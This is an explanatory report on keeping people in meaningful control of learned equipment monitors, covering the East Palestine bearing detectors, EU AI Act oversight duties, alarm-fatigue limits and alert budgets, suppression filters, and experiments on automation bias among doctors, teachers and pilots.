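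In February 2023 a Norfolk Southern freight train carrying hazardous chemicals derailed at East Palestine, Ohio, after a wheel bearing overheated. Trackside detectors measure the temperature of passing bearings and compare it with the air temperature. According to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Accident Investigation Summary Report HQ 2023 1813* (2024), a healthy bearing typically runs 20 to 25 degrees Fahrenheit above the air temperature. One detector recorded this bearing at 103 degrees above it. The next, 19 miles later at East Palestine, recorded 253 degrees and immediately radioed an alert to the crew. The engineer was already slowing the train because he expected a red signal.

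The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report on the accident lists the railway's limits. A crew had to stop and inspect a bearing between 170 and 200 degrees above the air temperature, or one that differed from its partner on the same axle by at least 115 degrees. Above 200 degrees, the car had to come off the train. A reading of 103 degrees was at least four times normal, but it met none of these conditions.

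If the bearing heated at a steady rate between the two detectors, it gained about 8 degrees a mile. It would have passed 170 degrees after 8 or 9 miles and 200 degrees after about 12, with no detector to measure it. According to the trade magazine Railway Age, the company's detectors are 14 miles apart on average. At that spacing, the next reading would have been about 213 degrees, high enough to trigger the most serious alert about five miles sooner than it came. Bearings don't always heat steadily, so this is only a rough estimate.

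Norfolk Southern also had a remote help desk that analysed trends in the readings. Railway Age reports that in 2022 the desk's analysis led to 876 stops before any alarm sounded. The desk could therefore act on a temperature that was rising but still below the alarm limits, yet this train continued to the next detector. Its crew could have stopped at any time, but no alarm had given them a reason to.

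*Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0* (Pereira, Ferreira and Paulo, 2026), a survey mainly about monitoring workers' fatigue, argues that telling operators how uncertain a system is doesn't help if they lack the authority to act on it. The train crew, by contrast, had the authority but not the information. A plant can create the same gap when a vendor's analysts watch the pump's trend from another city and the night technician sees only alarms. The technician should be able to see readings that are rising but still below the limit, and the analysts should be able to order a stop directly. The plant also needs a rule for when the analysts are busy.

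Trend analysis can also stop trains needlessly. In 2022 railway staff removed 158 cars because of trend analysis, or about one for every 5.5 stops. Some of the other stops may have been useful too, since crews may have fixed problems beside the track. But detectors took 2.2 billion readings that year, so a trend rule that wrongly flagged one in a million would have caused 2,200 needless stops.

These detectors used fixed thresholds, so the accident is not evidence about the accuracy of learned monitors. But the division of information and authority would have mattered in the same way if a learned model had produced the readings.

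### Legal duties and official guidance

As of 27 July 2026, Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively (European Commission, *Article 14*). Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output and stay aware of automation bias, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output in any particular situation, and to interrupt the system so that it halts in a safe state.

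For a monitor that only advises, interrupting the system means silencing its alerts while the pump keeps running. If the model also controls the pump, the designers have to work out what a safe state is, and stopping the reactor pump may not be safe.

A rule that no one person can cancel a stop is probably compatible with the right to disregard an output, because Article 14 does not prevent a plant from assigning oversight to a pair of people. A plant with a high-risk system should still get legal advice. Article 14 requires two people to confirm a result only for remote biometric identification, with exceptions for some police and border uses.

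Most pump monitors may fall outside these duties. The high-risk class includes AI used as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, but probably not a monitor that only helps a chemical plant schedule maintenance. The duties are also not yet in force. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the amending law moved them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

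In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier say that the Act divides responsibility for automation bias asymmetrically between the provider and the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Article 14 requires the provider to enable overseers to remain aware of the bias. A provider can put a warning on the screen, but the plant has to give a technician the twenty minutes to walk to the pump, because the provider can't.

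The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) also sorts AI systems into three levels, with the person keeping less authority as the level rises. In the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning (2024), level 1 covers AI that assists a person, level 2 covers AI that works in a team with a person and level 3 covers advanced automation. A monitor that only advises a maintenance planner would belong at level 1.

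CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian cybersecurity agencies, give plants more direct advice in *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*. Operational technology means the computers that run physical equipment. NSA (2025), one of the partner agencies, announced the guidance on 3 December. It creates no legal duties.

The agencies want plants to limit AI's active control of equipment when no person is involved, because a problem can escalate before operators notice it. If a system only makes recommendations, they suggest putting those through the plant's existing process for approving changes. An automatic order to inspect fits this advice if a person still decides on the repair. They add that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such settings.

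They also advise plants to set performance limits below which control returns to non-AI systems, and to train staff to check the AI's output against other sensors or their own senses. A plant that follows this advice needs to give someone the power to disconnect the monitor and tell the crew how to work without it. In one of their examples, a fictional monitor should warn of generator failures 30 days ahead, which would leave ample time for a person to review each alert.

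### Who answers for an override

CISA and ASD's ACSC say that people are ultimately responsible for functional safety. They advise organisations to assign clear roles, partly to avoid confusion over liability after an incident. They also want logs to record the AI under an identity separate from any person's account, so that investigators can tell whether a technician or the software closed an alert.

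The plant still has to decide who answers for what. The person who signs an override should answer for making the checks they recorded and for staying within their authority. The engineers answer for the monitor's measured performance and for stating which conditions their test covered. The manager who set the rules answers for whether people had the time and information to follow them. Courts may divide legal liability differently, depending on the country and the contracts.

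A plant should judge an override by what the person could have known at the time. In the pump example, the monitor flags about 478 pump-weeks a year that the technician does not, and 32 of them contain a fault. A technician who gives an honest all-clear in each case will be wrong 32 times, even though he is as accurate as the plant's test found. If managers blame him for each of these errors, he will learn to agree with the monitor, and his all-clear will stop being useful evidence.

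Each accepted alert needs a named person responsible for it, just as each override does. If technicians are named only when they override the monitor, agreeing with it becomes the safe choice for their careers, even when they know that the sensor is loose. The reviewer can examine a few of each every month and ask the same questions about both.

When the shift changes, the incoming technician should either re-sign the permit to keep the pump running or let it expire, since he may not accept the reason that satisfied his colleague. If a production manager tells the technician to keep the pump running, the manager's name should go on the permit.

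## Keeping alerts few enough to be judged

Clear authority to act on alerts is of little use to a crew that receives more of them than it can investigate. The crew has to ignore some alerts, and it may come to ignore important ones too. Alarm fatigue means responding to alarms more slowly, or not at all, after many that needed no action.

Most of the evidence comes from hospitals. *Reduction of Clinical Alarms in the Paediatric Intensive Care Unit* (Van de Ruit, 2025) cites studies in which 87 to 97 per cent of alarms in children's intensive care needed no action. *Predictive Monitoring of Critical Cardiorespiratory Alarms in Neonates Under Intensive Care* (Joshi, Peng and colleagues, 2019) cites a study in which nurses responded within a minute to only about a quarter of nearly 6,000 critical alarms. These rates don't apply to pumps, but people who monitor pumps probably stop responding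 to alarms for the same reasons.

### Why people stop responding

Ignoring an alarm can be rational. In the pump example, an inspection is worthwhile only if the chance of a fault is above 3.3 per cent, so a technician can sensibly ignore an alert that is right only 1.6 per cent of the time. Telling him to be more vigilant would waste his time, and the engineers should improve the alert or retire it.

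People rarely calculate such a threshold, though. In 1995 Bliss, Gilson and Deaton published an experiment on alarms of varying reliability and described the responses as probability matching, in which people respond to an alarm about as often as it is true. Matching takes account of the alarm's reliability, but it can miss most of the faults. Of the pump monitor's 575 alerts, 80 are correct, or 13.9 per cent. A crew that inspected the same percentage of alerts, chosen at random, would open 80 pumps and find only about 11 of the 80 faults, although the average alert is well worth inspecting.

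A crew may also trust every alarm but not have time to respond. Van de Ruit reports that Bonafide and colleagues found slower responses among nurses exposed to frequent alarms that needed no action. Distrust could explain this, but so could overload, because more alarms leave less time for each.

Through habituation, a person's reaction to a signal can fade just because the signal is repeated, even if it is still reliable and the person has time to respond.

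The plant's log can help distinguish these causes. A crew that responds promptly to strong alerts but ignores weak ones is probably behaving rationally. If it responds slowly to both, but only in busy weeks, it is probably overloaded. Habituation is more likely if the response to one alert declines over several months while the alert's positive predictive value and the crew's workload stay the same.

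Klopfenstein, Flint and colleagues write in *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets* that it is unknown whether reducing alarms that need no action also reduces alarm fatigue. Researchers had a validated questionnaire for measuring this fatigue in intensive-care staff, but had not yet used it to test a remedy. A plant that cuts its alerts should therefore check whether the crew responds faster to those that remain.

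### Alarm limits for control rooms

The three main guides to alarm systems in process plants are the American standard ISA-18.2, the international standard IEC 62682, and EEMUA 191, from an association of equipment users. *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), from the Institution of Chemical Engineers' Safety Centre, gives the limits these guides set for a large plant with a central control room.

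| | ISA-18.2 and IEC 62682 | EEMUA 191 |
|---|---|---|
| **Average alarms per operator console in ten minutes** | About 1 | About 1 |
| **Most alarms in any ten minutes** | 10 | 20 |
| **Alarms that stay active for a long time, such as 24 hours** | Fewer than 5 | Fewer than 10 |
| **Share of time in an alarm flood** | Under 1% | None listed |
| **Share of alarms with the highest priority** | About 5% | About 5% |

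The first limit allows for the time an operator needs to assess a problem, correct it and see the process recover. The Centre expects this to take about ten minutes on average. An alarm flood starts when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ends when fewer than five do.

Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* gives a stricter figure for EEMUA 191 of fewer than ten alarms in the first ten minutes after a major upset. The Centre also worked from the 2013 edition, and EEMUA published a newer one, *Alarm Systems*, in 2024, so a plant should check the current text before adopting a limit.

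Some workplaces far exceed these limits. One alarm every ten minutes is 144 a day. At an Australian gas plant where explosions killed two people in 1998, operators received 300 to 400 alarms a day and routinely ignored them, according to HPOG's *Alarm handling*. During one incident there, they received 8,500 in a 12-hour shift, or about 118 every ten minutes.

Staff at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, faced a barrage of alarms for five hours before the explosion and fires there on 24 July 1994, according to *Why is alarm management an issue?* from HSE, Britain's workplace-safety regulator. HSE's case summary, *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, reports that a control valve was shut while the control system showed it as open. The operators' screens gave them no proper overview of the process, and the number of alarms made their response less effective.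 Staff also tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down.

A flood like this can happen without any false alarms, in which case making each alarm more accurate would not help operators much. A shut valve can raise the level in the vessel before it, cut the flow to the one after it and disturb pressures in both. Each reading then crosses its own limit, so operators may get dozens of correct alarms and still have to work out the single cause.

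HSE recommends that every alarm have a defined response and leave the operator enough time to carry it out. Engineers can apply the same test before they release an alert from a learned monitor. If they can't write down what the operator should do, they can put the reading on a trend screen instead.

However, the limits in the standards don't protect a maintenance crew. At one alarm every ten minutes, a control room would get about 1,000 a week. The pump monitor produces only 11.5 alerts a week, but each leads to a two-hour inspection, so a plant needs a separate limit based on the crew's working hours. Alerts that also appear in the control room count towards the operator's limit, since IEC's *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022) covers every alarm that reaches the operator through the control system.

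### An alert budget

To set that limit, the plant starts with the hours its crew can spend on investigations. If the crew has 12 hours a week and each alert takes two hours, including travel and paperwork, the crew can investigate six alerts a week, or 300 over the 50 weeks.

A threshold that produced exactly 300 alerts would leave no slack. If alerts arrive at random at an average of six a week, more than six will arrive in about 39 per cent of weeks, and the backlog will tend to grow. At an average of four a week, that falls to about 11 per cent. The plant therefore plans for 200 alerts and keeps the other four hours a week for busy periods, technicians' concerns and random checks.

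Engineers then sort the silent run's scores from highest to lowest and count down to the 200th alert. That alert's score, say 4.1, becomes the new threshold. The table shows invented results for several thresholds, again assuming that a missed fault costs as much as 30 inspections.

| Alerts a year | Hours a week | Faults caught | Positive predictive value | Total cost, in inspections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
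| **575 (original threshold)** | 23 | 80 | 13.9% | 1,175 |
| **300** | 12 | 72 | 24% | 1,140 |
| **200** | 8 | 65 | 32.5% | 1,250 |
| **95 (strong alerts only)** | 3.8 | 50 | 52.6% | 1,595 |

With a budget of 200 alerts, the plant misses 15 of the 80 faults that the monitor used to catch. Eight of those 15 are among the 275 lowest-scoring alerts. Only 2.9 per cent of those alerts are real, which is below the cost threshold, so the crew should not check them even if it has time.

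The other seven faults are among the next 100 alerts. Inspecting all 100 would take 200 hours a year and save the equivalent of 210 inspections, so the manager has good reason to add labour. If the manager refuses, the decision to miss about seven faults a year should be recorded under the manager's name.

Keeping the original threshold would be worse, because a crew with time for 300 inspections would have 575 alerts to choose from. If it chose at random, it would find about 42 faults, compared with 72 if it inspected the 300 with the highest scores.

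The higher threshold may miss fewer faults than the table shows. Damage usually grows, so a bearing that scores 3.5 this week may reach 4.1 in a month. The alert would then come later, but the fault would still be caught. Engineers can check this by replaying past failures and comparing the remaining warning time with the repair time.

### Whether learned monitors reduce the load

A learned monitor can add alerts or replace a noisier alarm. *The Clinical Utility of Traditional and Machine Learning Alarms* (2026) compares three kinds of alarm using the records of 526 acutely ill patients who received hospital care at home. The first was a set of threshold alarms that clinical teams had chosen for heart rate, breathing rate and falls. The second used the National Early Warning Score, a fixed formula that adds up points for abnormal vital signs. The third was a learned detector of anomalies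 in heart rate, breathing rate and activity. The researchers counted an alarm as useful if it pointed to a change in treatment.

| | Threshold | Score | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alarms per 1,000 patient-hours** | 132 | 5 | 32 |
| **Positive predictive value** | 7.3% | 24.7% | 18.1% |
| **Useful alarms per 1,000 patient-hours** | 9.6 | 1.2 | 5.8 |
| **AUC for safety events** | 0.557 | 0.578 | 0.656 |

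The third row is the product of the first two. Compared with the thresholds, the learned monitor cut alarms by 76 per cent but also cut useful alarms by about 40 per cent. The score cut alarms by 96 per cent and useful alarms by 87 per cent. Several alarms can point to the same event, so the share of events missed may be smaller than the share of useful alarms lost. Stricter thresholds would also have reduced the number of alarms, so the lower count alone doesn't show that learning helped. The AUC is better evidence of that, but 0.656 is a weak result.

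Biofourmis, a remote-monitoring company, funded the study. Because the researchers worked from past records, they could not show that staff respond faster when they get fewer alarms. The numbers don't carry over to pumps, which don't move around as patients do. But a plant can make the same comparison on its own machines. It should include the third row, because a vendor who reports only the first two can make a monitor that misses most faults look excellent.

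In an older study, Joshi and colleagues analysed over 34,000 hours of monitoring from 55 premature infants, with 278,000 yellow (advisory) alarms and 70,000 red (critical) ones. Whenever a yellow alarm sounded, their model predicted whether a red one would soon follow. The best version, which used the previous two minutes of data, predicted 26 per cent of the red alarms, typically 18 seconds early, and added 7 per cent more red alarms.

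By itself, the model slightly increased the alarm load. The proposal also called for silencing all yellow alarms, which would account for the entire drop in audible alarms from 348,000 to about 75,000. The model was meant to give back some of the early warning that nurses would lose. An extra 18 seconds may not help much on a ward where nurses take over a minute to respond to most red alarms.

If the model fails to predict a red alarm, the alarm still sounds at the usual limit, which is an important safeguard. The model's accuracy on new infants is less certain, because the researchers split the data at random by alarm, so the same infant could appear in both the training and test sets.

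Van de Ruit tried to build a model that could identify which alarms in a children's intensive-care unit in Rotterdam needed action. She described the unit's alarms using data from 2,582 patients, but could label the data in enough detail to train the model for only 26. The best model correctly identified 36 to 49 per cent of the alarms that needed action and 51 to 70 per cent of those that didn't. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the two rates, was about 50 per cent, the same as guessing. As a filter, it would have hidden more than half of the alarms that needed action, and she judged it unsuitable for clinical use.

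She blames the small dataset, the lack of clinical context, and the labels, which she had to assign afterwards. This was a master's thesis on one unit, so it doesn't show that such a model is impossible. She also interviewed four nurses and a psychologist, and learned that an alarm that needs no action can still serve as an early warning. A model that divides alarms into useful and useless may therefore discard information that staff rely on.

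Labels can also teach a model to hide alarms for real emergencies. Klopfenstein and colleagues devised rules for labelling millions of alarms automatically, because labelling them by hand is too slow. Under their rules, an alarm counts as actionable if staff changed a treatment, such as a drug dose or a ventilator setting, within a certain time. If a tired nurse ignored the alarm for a real emergency, the rules could label it as needing no action, and a model trained on those labels would learn to hide similar alarms. A plant that labels alerts by whether someone opened a work order would have the same problem.

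### Ranking, delaying and grouping

A plant should fix its worst alarms before buying a learned model, since that work doesn't require one. Snelgar's dissertation describes a six-month investigation of the worst-performing alarms at an industrial site that had never managed its alarms. Snelgar identified improvements that could cut the alarm rate by 40 per cent, though this is an estimate for one site.

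Many of the worst alarms chatter, switching on and off repeatedly. The IChemE Safety Centre traces this to faulty hardware or to missing delays and deadbands. A deadband is a gap between the level at which an alarm starts and the level at which it stops. If an alarm starts at 8 bar and stops only below 7.8, a pressure that wavers slightly around 8 will set it off once instead of repeatedly.

A delay holds back an alert until the condition has lasted a set time. Joshi and colleagues mention ten seconds for bedside monitors, which gives a reading time to return to normal. If the pump monitor calculates a score every hour, requiring three high scores in a row would remove alerts caused by a single passing lorry and delay real ones by two hours. That hardly matters for a fault that takes two months to develop, but it would leave no warning of one that takes two hours. Delays also don't stop false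 alerts from a loose accelerometer, because it keeps producing high scores.

Ranking alerts, as in EDF's daily report, fixes the number of inspections instead of the alert threshold. The crew inspects the four highest-scoring pumps each week, even if a change in operating speed has tripled the number of alerts. The lower-ranked pumps stay on the list. However, the crew will open healthy pumps when few are faulty, and will leave several faulty ones waiting when many are. Ranking works best for faults that develop slowly, and the plant should keep an immediate alarm for those that develop fast.

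Grouping alerts is the best remedy when one cause produces many of them. Van de Ruit gives the example of a bedside monitor and a ventilator that both sound when a patient's oxygen drops. In a plant, a change of speed might trigger alerts on forty pumps, and the software could combine these alerts into one message. That message could hide a damaged bearing in one of the pumps, so it should list every pump and highlight any whose score is much higher than the others' or was already rising before the speed changed.

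### Filters and the alerts they hide

A learned filter is a second model that suppresses alerts it classifies as false. *Temporal Signal Modeling for ICU False Alarm Reduction* (2026), a preprint, tests one on 498 recordings of alarms for dangerous heart rhythms, 158 of them real. The filter divides the last minute of each recording into six parts and measures how the signals change from one part to the next. It had an AUC of 0.82, compared with 0.64 for a version that processed the minute as a whole.

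The paper's error analysis also lists 65 real alarms that the filter classed as false. If the analysis covered all 158 real alarms, the filter would have hidden 41 per cent of them. A more cautious setting would hide fewer but let more false alarms through. The paper cites an earlier filter that used five minutes of data and recognised 94 per cent of real alarms, so even that filter would hide about 6 in every 100. That is hard to accept when the alarm may mean that a patient's heart has stopped.

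These mistakes are hard to discover, because nobody opens a pump whose alert the filter has hidden. Suppose a filter cuts the pump alerts from 575 to 200, with the same results as the higher threshold in the budget. The positive predictive value rises from 13.9 to 32.5 per cent, but the 375 hidden alerts include 15 real faults that do not appear in the figures. If engineers later retrain the filter and treat hidden alerts as false, it will learn to hide more real faults like these.

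The crew should inspect a random sample of the alerts that the filter suppresses. The software should select these alerts as they occur and send them out as ordinary work orders, so that the crew doesn't know which ones were suppressed. Selecting them at the end of the quarter would be too late, because a faulty pump may have failed or been repaired by then.

If the crew inspected only 30 of the 375 hidden alerts, it would have a 28 per cent chance of finding none of the 15 faults. With 75 inspections, that chance falls to 3 per cent, and the crew would expect to find three faults. Even if it found none in 75, up to about 13 faults could still be hidden. Auditing 75 alerts takes three hours a week, which is most of the slack in the budget, so the plant has to allow for it when deciding how many alerts the filter should pass.

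A plant can limit the risk further by running the filter at first in a trial mode that only marks the alerts it would suppress. Once the filter is in use, engineers should search the suppressed alerts after every breakdown. Alerts for fast or dangerous faults should bypass the filter, because a sampled audit will leave most hidden alerts uninspected and one missed fault may injure someone.

The plant should also decide in advance which audit result would make it change the filter. Three faults in 75 inspections is a rate of 4 per cent, just above the 3.3 per cent at which an inspection is worthwhile. However, the true rate could be from about 1 to 11 per cent. The engineers should then look first at the suppressed alerts that came closest to passing. In this example, 7 per cent of the closest 100 are real, so the filter should let those 100 through if the crew has time to inspect them.

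## Keeping human review independent of the monitor

A technician who checks the cooling-water pump after an alert adds useful evidence only if he would notice if the monitor were wrong. Automation bias makes this less likely and leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong alert or recommendation despite available evidence against it. For example, a technician might replace the bearing that the monitor flagged without noticing that it runs cool and quiet. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the monitor didn't flag it, as when a technician walks past a rough-sounding pump because the screen shows no alert.

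People can also give sound advice too little weight. Algorithm aversion is one cause, and a remedy for automation bias may make the problem worse. If a manager tells the crew to be sceptical of the monitor, the crew may open fewer healthy pumps but also leave more damaged ones running.

In the pump example, the monitor raises 495 false alerts a year and misses 20 faults. Acting on a false alert usually costs one inspection. A technician who judges every pump independently flags 12 of those 20 faults. If he flagged only 6 because the monitor had raised no alert, the plant would miss 6 more faults, each costing as much as 30 inspections. Errors of omission are therefore the greater danger in this plant, but most of the recent experiments tested errors of commission.

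### The work that automation leaves to people

In her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation", the cognitive psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating most of a job can make the rest harder. Operators keep the tasks that designers couldn't automate. They have to watch a system that rarely fails, which is exhausting, and take over when it does. By then they are out of practice, because the system has been doing the ordinary work that kept them skilled. Bainbridge concluded that operators need more training after automation, because their interventions are rare but crucial.

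Before the plant had a monitor, the technician might have listened to all 200 pumps every week, or about 10,000 times a year. If he now visits only the pumps the monitor flags, and the budget allows 200 alerts a year, he listens 200 times. He hears fewer healthy pumps and may forget how each one normally sounds. But he learns more from each visit, because the crew opens the pumps he visits and finds damage in about a third of them. He may therefore get worse at noticing trouble on his own but better at diagnosing pumps the monitor has flagged.

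### Colonoscopy and loss of skill

Recent research has tried to measure the loss of skill that Bainbridge argued would occur. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, covers a 2025 colonoscopy study of doctors whose clinics introduced AI to help them find growths in the bowel. When the doctors worked without AI, their detection rate was 28.4 per cent before the introduction and 22.4 per cent after it.

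A comparison of two periods can't show that AI caused the fall, because the patients or the doctors' workload may also have changed. The lower rate also doesn't prove that the doctors lost skill. A doctor used to seeing suspicious spots marked on the screen may look less carefully without the marks, yet still be able to find the growths when concentrating. Reminders to concentrate might be enough in that case, but doctors who had lost skill would need practice.

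*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
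| **Seven less experienced doctors** | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| **Six experienced doctors** | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they were using it. Neither group's performance changed significantly between the first phase and the last, so the trial found no lasting gain or loss of skill. But the estimate for the experienced doctors is compatible with a fall from 28.3 to about 23 per cent. The less experienced doctors were gaining practice throughout the trial, which may have hidden a loss, and three of them performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

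These studies don't settle whether AI erodes doctors' skill, and they are only indirect evidence about plants. The colonoscopy AI assists a doctor during every examination, whereas a pump monitor changes which machines a technician examines. Before introducing the monitor, a plant can give its technicians the listening test described earlier, then repeat it each year with new recordings.

### Experiments with wrong advice

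*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 in which 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They could choose to consult recommendations from the language model ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

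The physicians with error-free recommendations scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3 per cent for those with flawed ones. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The preferred diagnosis was right in 90.5 per cent of cases in the error-free group and 76.1 per cent in the flawed group. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* adds that about 70 per cent of participants consulted ChatGPT, although this was optional.

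The trial had no group working without AI, so some of the difference may reflect good advice that the second group didn't get, as well as harm from the bad advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals in which wrong advice did reduce accuracy below the baseline.

The 14 points also aren't a good estimate of the loss in daily work, because half the cases contained errors. If only one in twenty had, and each error did the same harm, the average loss would be about 1.4 points. Each error might do more harm in practice, though, because people who rarely see a mistake may stop checking.

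In a mammogram experiment, Dratsch and colleagues first tried to build radiologists' trust in AI suggestions. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
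|---|---|---|
| **Inexperienced** | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| **Moderately experienced** | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| **Very experienced** | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience reduced the effect but didn't remove it. The review warns against applying these figures directly to practice, since the AI was simulated.

In the physicians' trial and the mammogram experiment, people might have followed the same wrong advice if it had come from a colleague. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested whether the source matters in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*. They showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's answers, a list of which were right and wrong, and a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. Each teacher saw work that deserved either 8 or 2, so the proposed mark was either too harsh or too lenient. The researchers randomly labelled it as coming from a colleague or an AI system, then measured how far each teacher's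 own mark was from the deserved one.

When the proposed mark was too harsh, teachers' marks were on average 1.39 points from the fair mark if they thought the proposal came from a colleague, and 1.59 points if they thought it came from AI. The researchers' regression estimate for the effect of the AI label is 0.30 points (22 per cent), larger than the simple difference between the averages of 0.20 points (14 per cent). When the proposed mark was too lenient, the label made no detectable difference.

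A teacher who kept the harsh mark would be 3 points away from the fair one. Teachers who thought the harsh mark came from a colleague were nearly 1.5 points away on average, even though they had a list of correct answers. Every teacher saw a proposed mark, so some of this gap may be ordinary disagreement about marking. But people seem to be drawn towards any suggested answer, and the AI label added only a little to that effect.

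Teachers rated the AI less favourably than the colleague, yet deferred to it more when it was harsh. The researchers attribute over half of the effect to the ability and responsibility that teachers saw in the AI, which is hard to reconcile with those low ratings. In *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, Dolan (2026) quotes Megalokonomou's caution that each teacher marked a single piece of work, whereas real grading is more complex and involves repeated use of AI. In a plant, a technician who says he distrusts the monitor may still follow it, so the manager should look at what he does with wrong alerts instead of asking whether he trusts them.

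### When people discount good advice

Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI adoption by human experts*, found the opposite error among 372 Danish primary-care physicians. The physicians read descriptions of patients with a possible urinary tract infection and decided on a diagnosis and treatment before and after receiving a test signal. The researchers randomly labelled the signal as an AI prediction or a urine dipstick result, while keeping its accuracy the same.

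Physicians changed their estimates 41 per cent less in response to an AI prediction than to an equally accurate dipstick result. For example, where the dipstick would have moved an estimate by 20 percentage points, the AI would have moved it by about 12. Roughly a third of the physicians largely ignored the AI. According to records, these physicians used less technology at their clinics but practised and prescribed similarly to the others.

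The physicians who used the AI also ignored that positive and negative results weren't equally informative. Like the radiologists in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, they counted overlapping evidence twice. The AI signal led to more antibiotic prescribing in this setting, so giving it less weight overall didn't protect patients from unnecessary treatment.

This survey used imagined patients, and physicians know dipsticks well but were unfamiliar with the AI tool. They may have doubted its stated accuracy, which would be reasonable if its developer had not yet tested it in their clinics. A plant can expect its technicians to have similar doubts about a new monitor. A silent run on the plant's own pumps should give them a better reason to believe the stated accuracy than a vendor's brochure would.

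### Evidence from cockpits and control rooms

Pilots also follow wrong automated advice. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a simulator study by Mosier and colleagues in which an engine caught fire and an automated checklist told pilots to shut down the wrong engine. Seventy-five per cent did so, compared with 25 per cent of pilots using a traditional checklist. In another simulator study, every pilot who received a false alert to shut down an engine did so, although they insisted in interviews that they would only have reduced its power.

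Errors of omission appear in similar work. In a 2005 simulation, experienced air-traffic controllers used a device that warned them of conflicts between aircraft several minutes in advance. When the device missed a conflict, considerably fewer controllers noticed it than when they worked without the device. A later study by Mosier and colleagues found that experienced pilots were more prone to errors of omission than inexperienced ones. Experience may therefore help a radiologist reject a wrong suggestion but not help a pilot notice what an alarm missed.

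Errors of omission and commission also appeared when Lyell and colleagues gave 120 medical students a simulated prescribing system. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, wrong advice in simple cases increased omission errors by 33.3 per cent and commission errors by 65.8 per cent, compared with working without advice.

The effects may be smaller among people doing their own jobs. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reports nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. All four used experts on tasks that fitted their work. Five of the nine that found it used paid online workers who had no stake in the task and probably wanted to finish quickly. But the pilots in the engine-fire study were also doing a familiar job, so expertise alone doesn't reliably prevent the bias.

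*Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) describes a simulated control room for making formaldehyde, which is a closer match to a plant. One group follows procedures on a screen, while another also receives AI suggestions and the root cause of a predicted failure before the alarm. Comparing the groups can show whether the suggestions help operators, but to measure automation bias, researchers would also need to give some operators wrong suggestions and leave some faults without an alarm.

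The sizes of the medical effects shouldn't be applied to plants, because physicians in the trials read written advice about a case they could not physically check, while a crew can open a pump. The tendency to check less when checking takes effort probably does carry over, for example when a crew would have to walk twenty minutes to the pump. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to correct AI errors when a correction required extra work.

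Control-room operators probably miss problems as the controllers missed conflicts, because they too watch many things with a device that usually warns them. In the pump example, 86 per cent of alerts are false, but 99.8 per cent of pump-weeks without an alert are healthy. The crew may therefore learn to distrust alerts and to assume that a pump without one is healthy. Training technicians to trust the monitor less would address neither problem well.

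Researchers still know little about how this trust builds up. Rønning (2026), in *An Experimental Study of AI Decision Support and Human Judgment*, registered an experiment to test whether managers who receive helpful AI advice on two cases are more likely to follow misleading advice on a third. The experiment recruited 102 eligible managers instead of the planned 200, so it may miss a modest effect. The registry lists no results.

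### Whether following the monitor is a fault

Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish weak from strong automation bias. In the weak form, which they compare to negligence, a person follows the system without looking at available evidence that contradicts it. In the strong form, the person looks at that evidence but still follows the system because they trust it more.

They don't treat every unchecked alert as bias. If a technician has forty alerts and one hour, he can't realistically get the evidence that would show which are false. His manager should fix the workload instead of sending him on a course about bias.

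Their example of the strong form is an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, in which 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue. In 67 of 560 estimates made with AI, the experts adopted an AI recommendation that contradicted their own assessment. Twenty-nine of these changes improved the estimate, while 38 replaced a correct evaluation with a wrong one. Jovchevski and colleagues count those 38, about 7 per cent of the estimates, as automation bias. Time pressure didn't make these errors more frequent, but it made them larger.

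Anyone who follows a good adviser will sometimes unknowingly give up a correct answer, so it is fairer to ask how often the changes helped than to count only the harmful ones. In this experiment, 43 per cent of the changes helped (95 per cent confidence interval roughly 32 to 55 per cent), so the experts may have done no worse than if they had chosen between the two answers at random.

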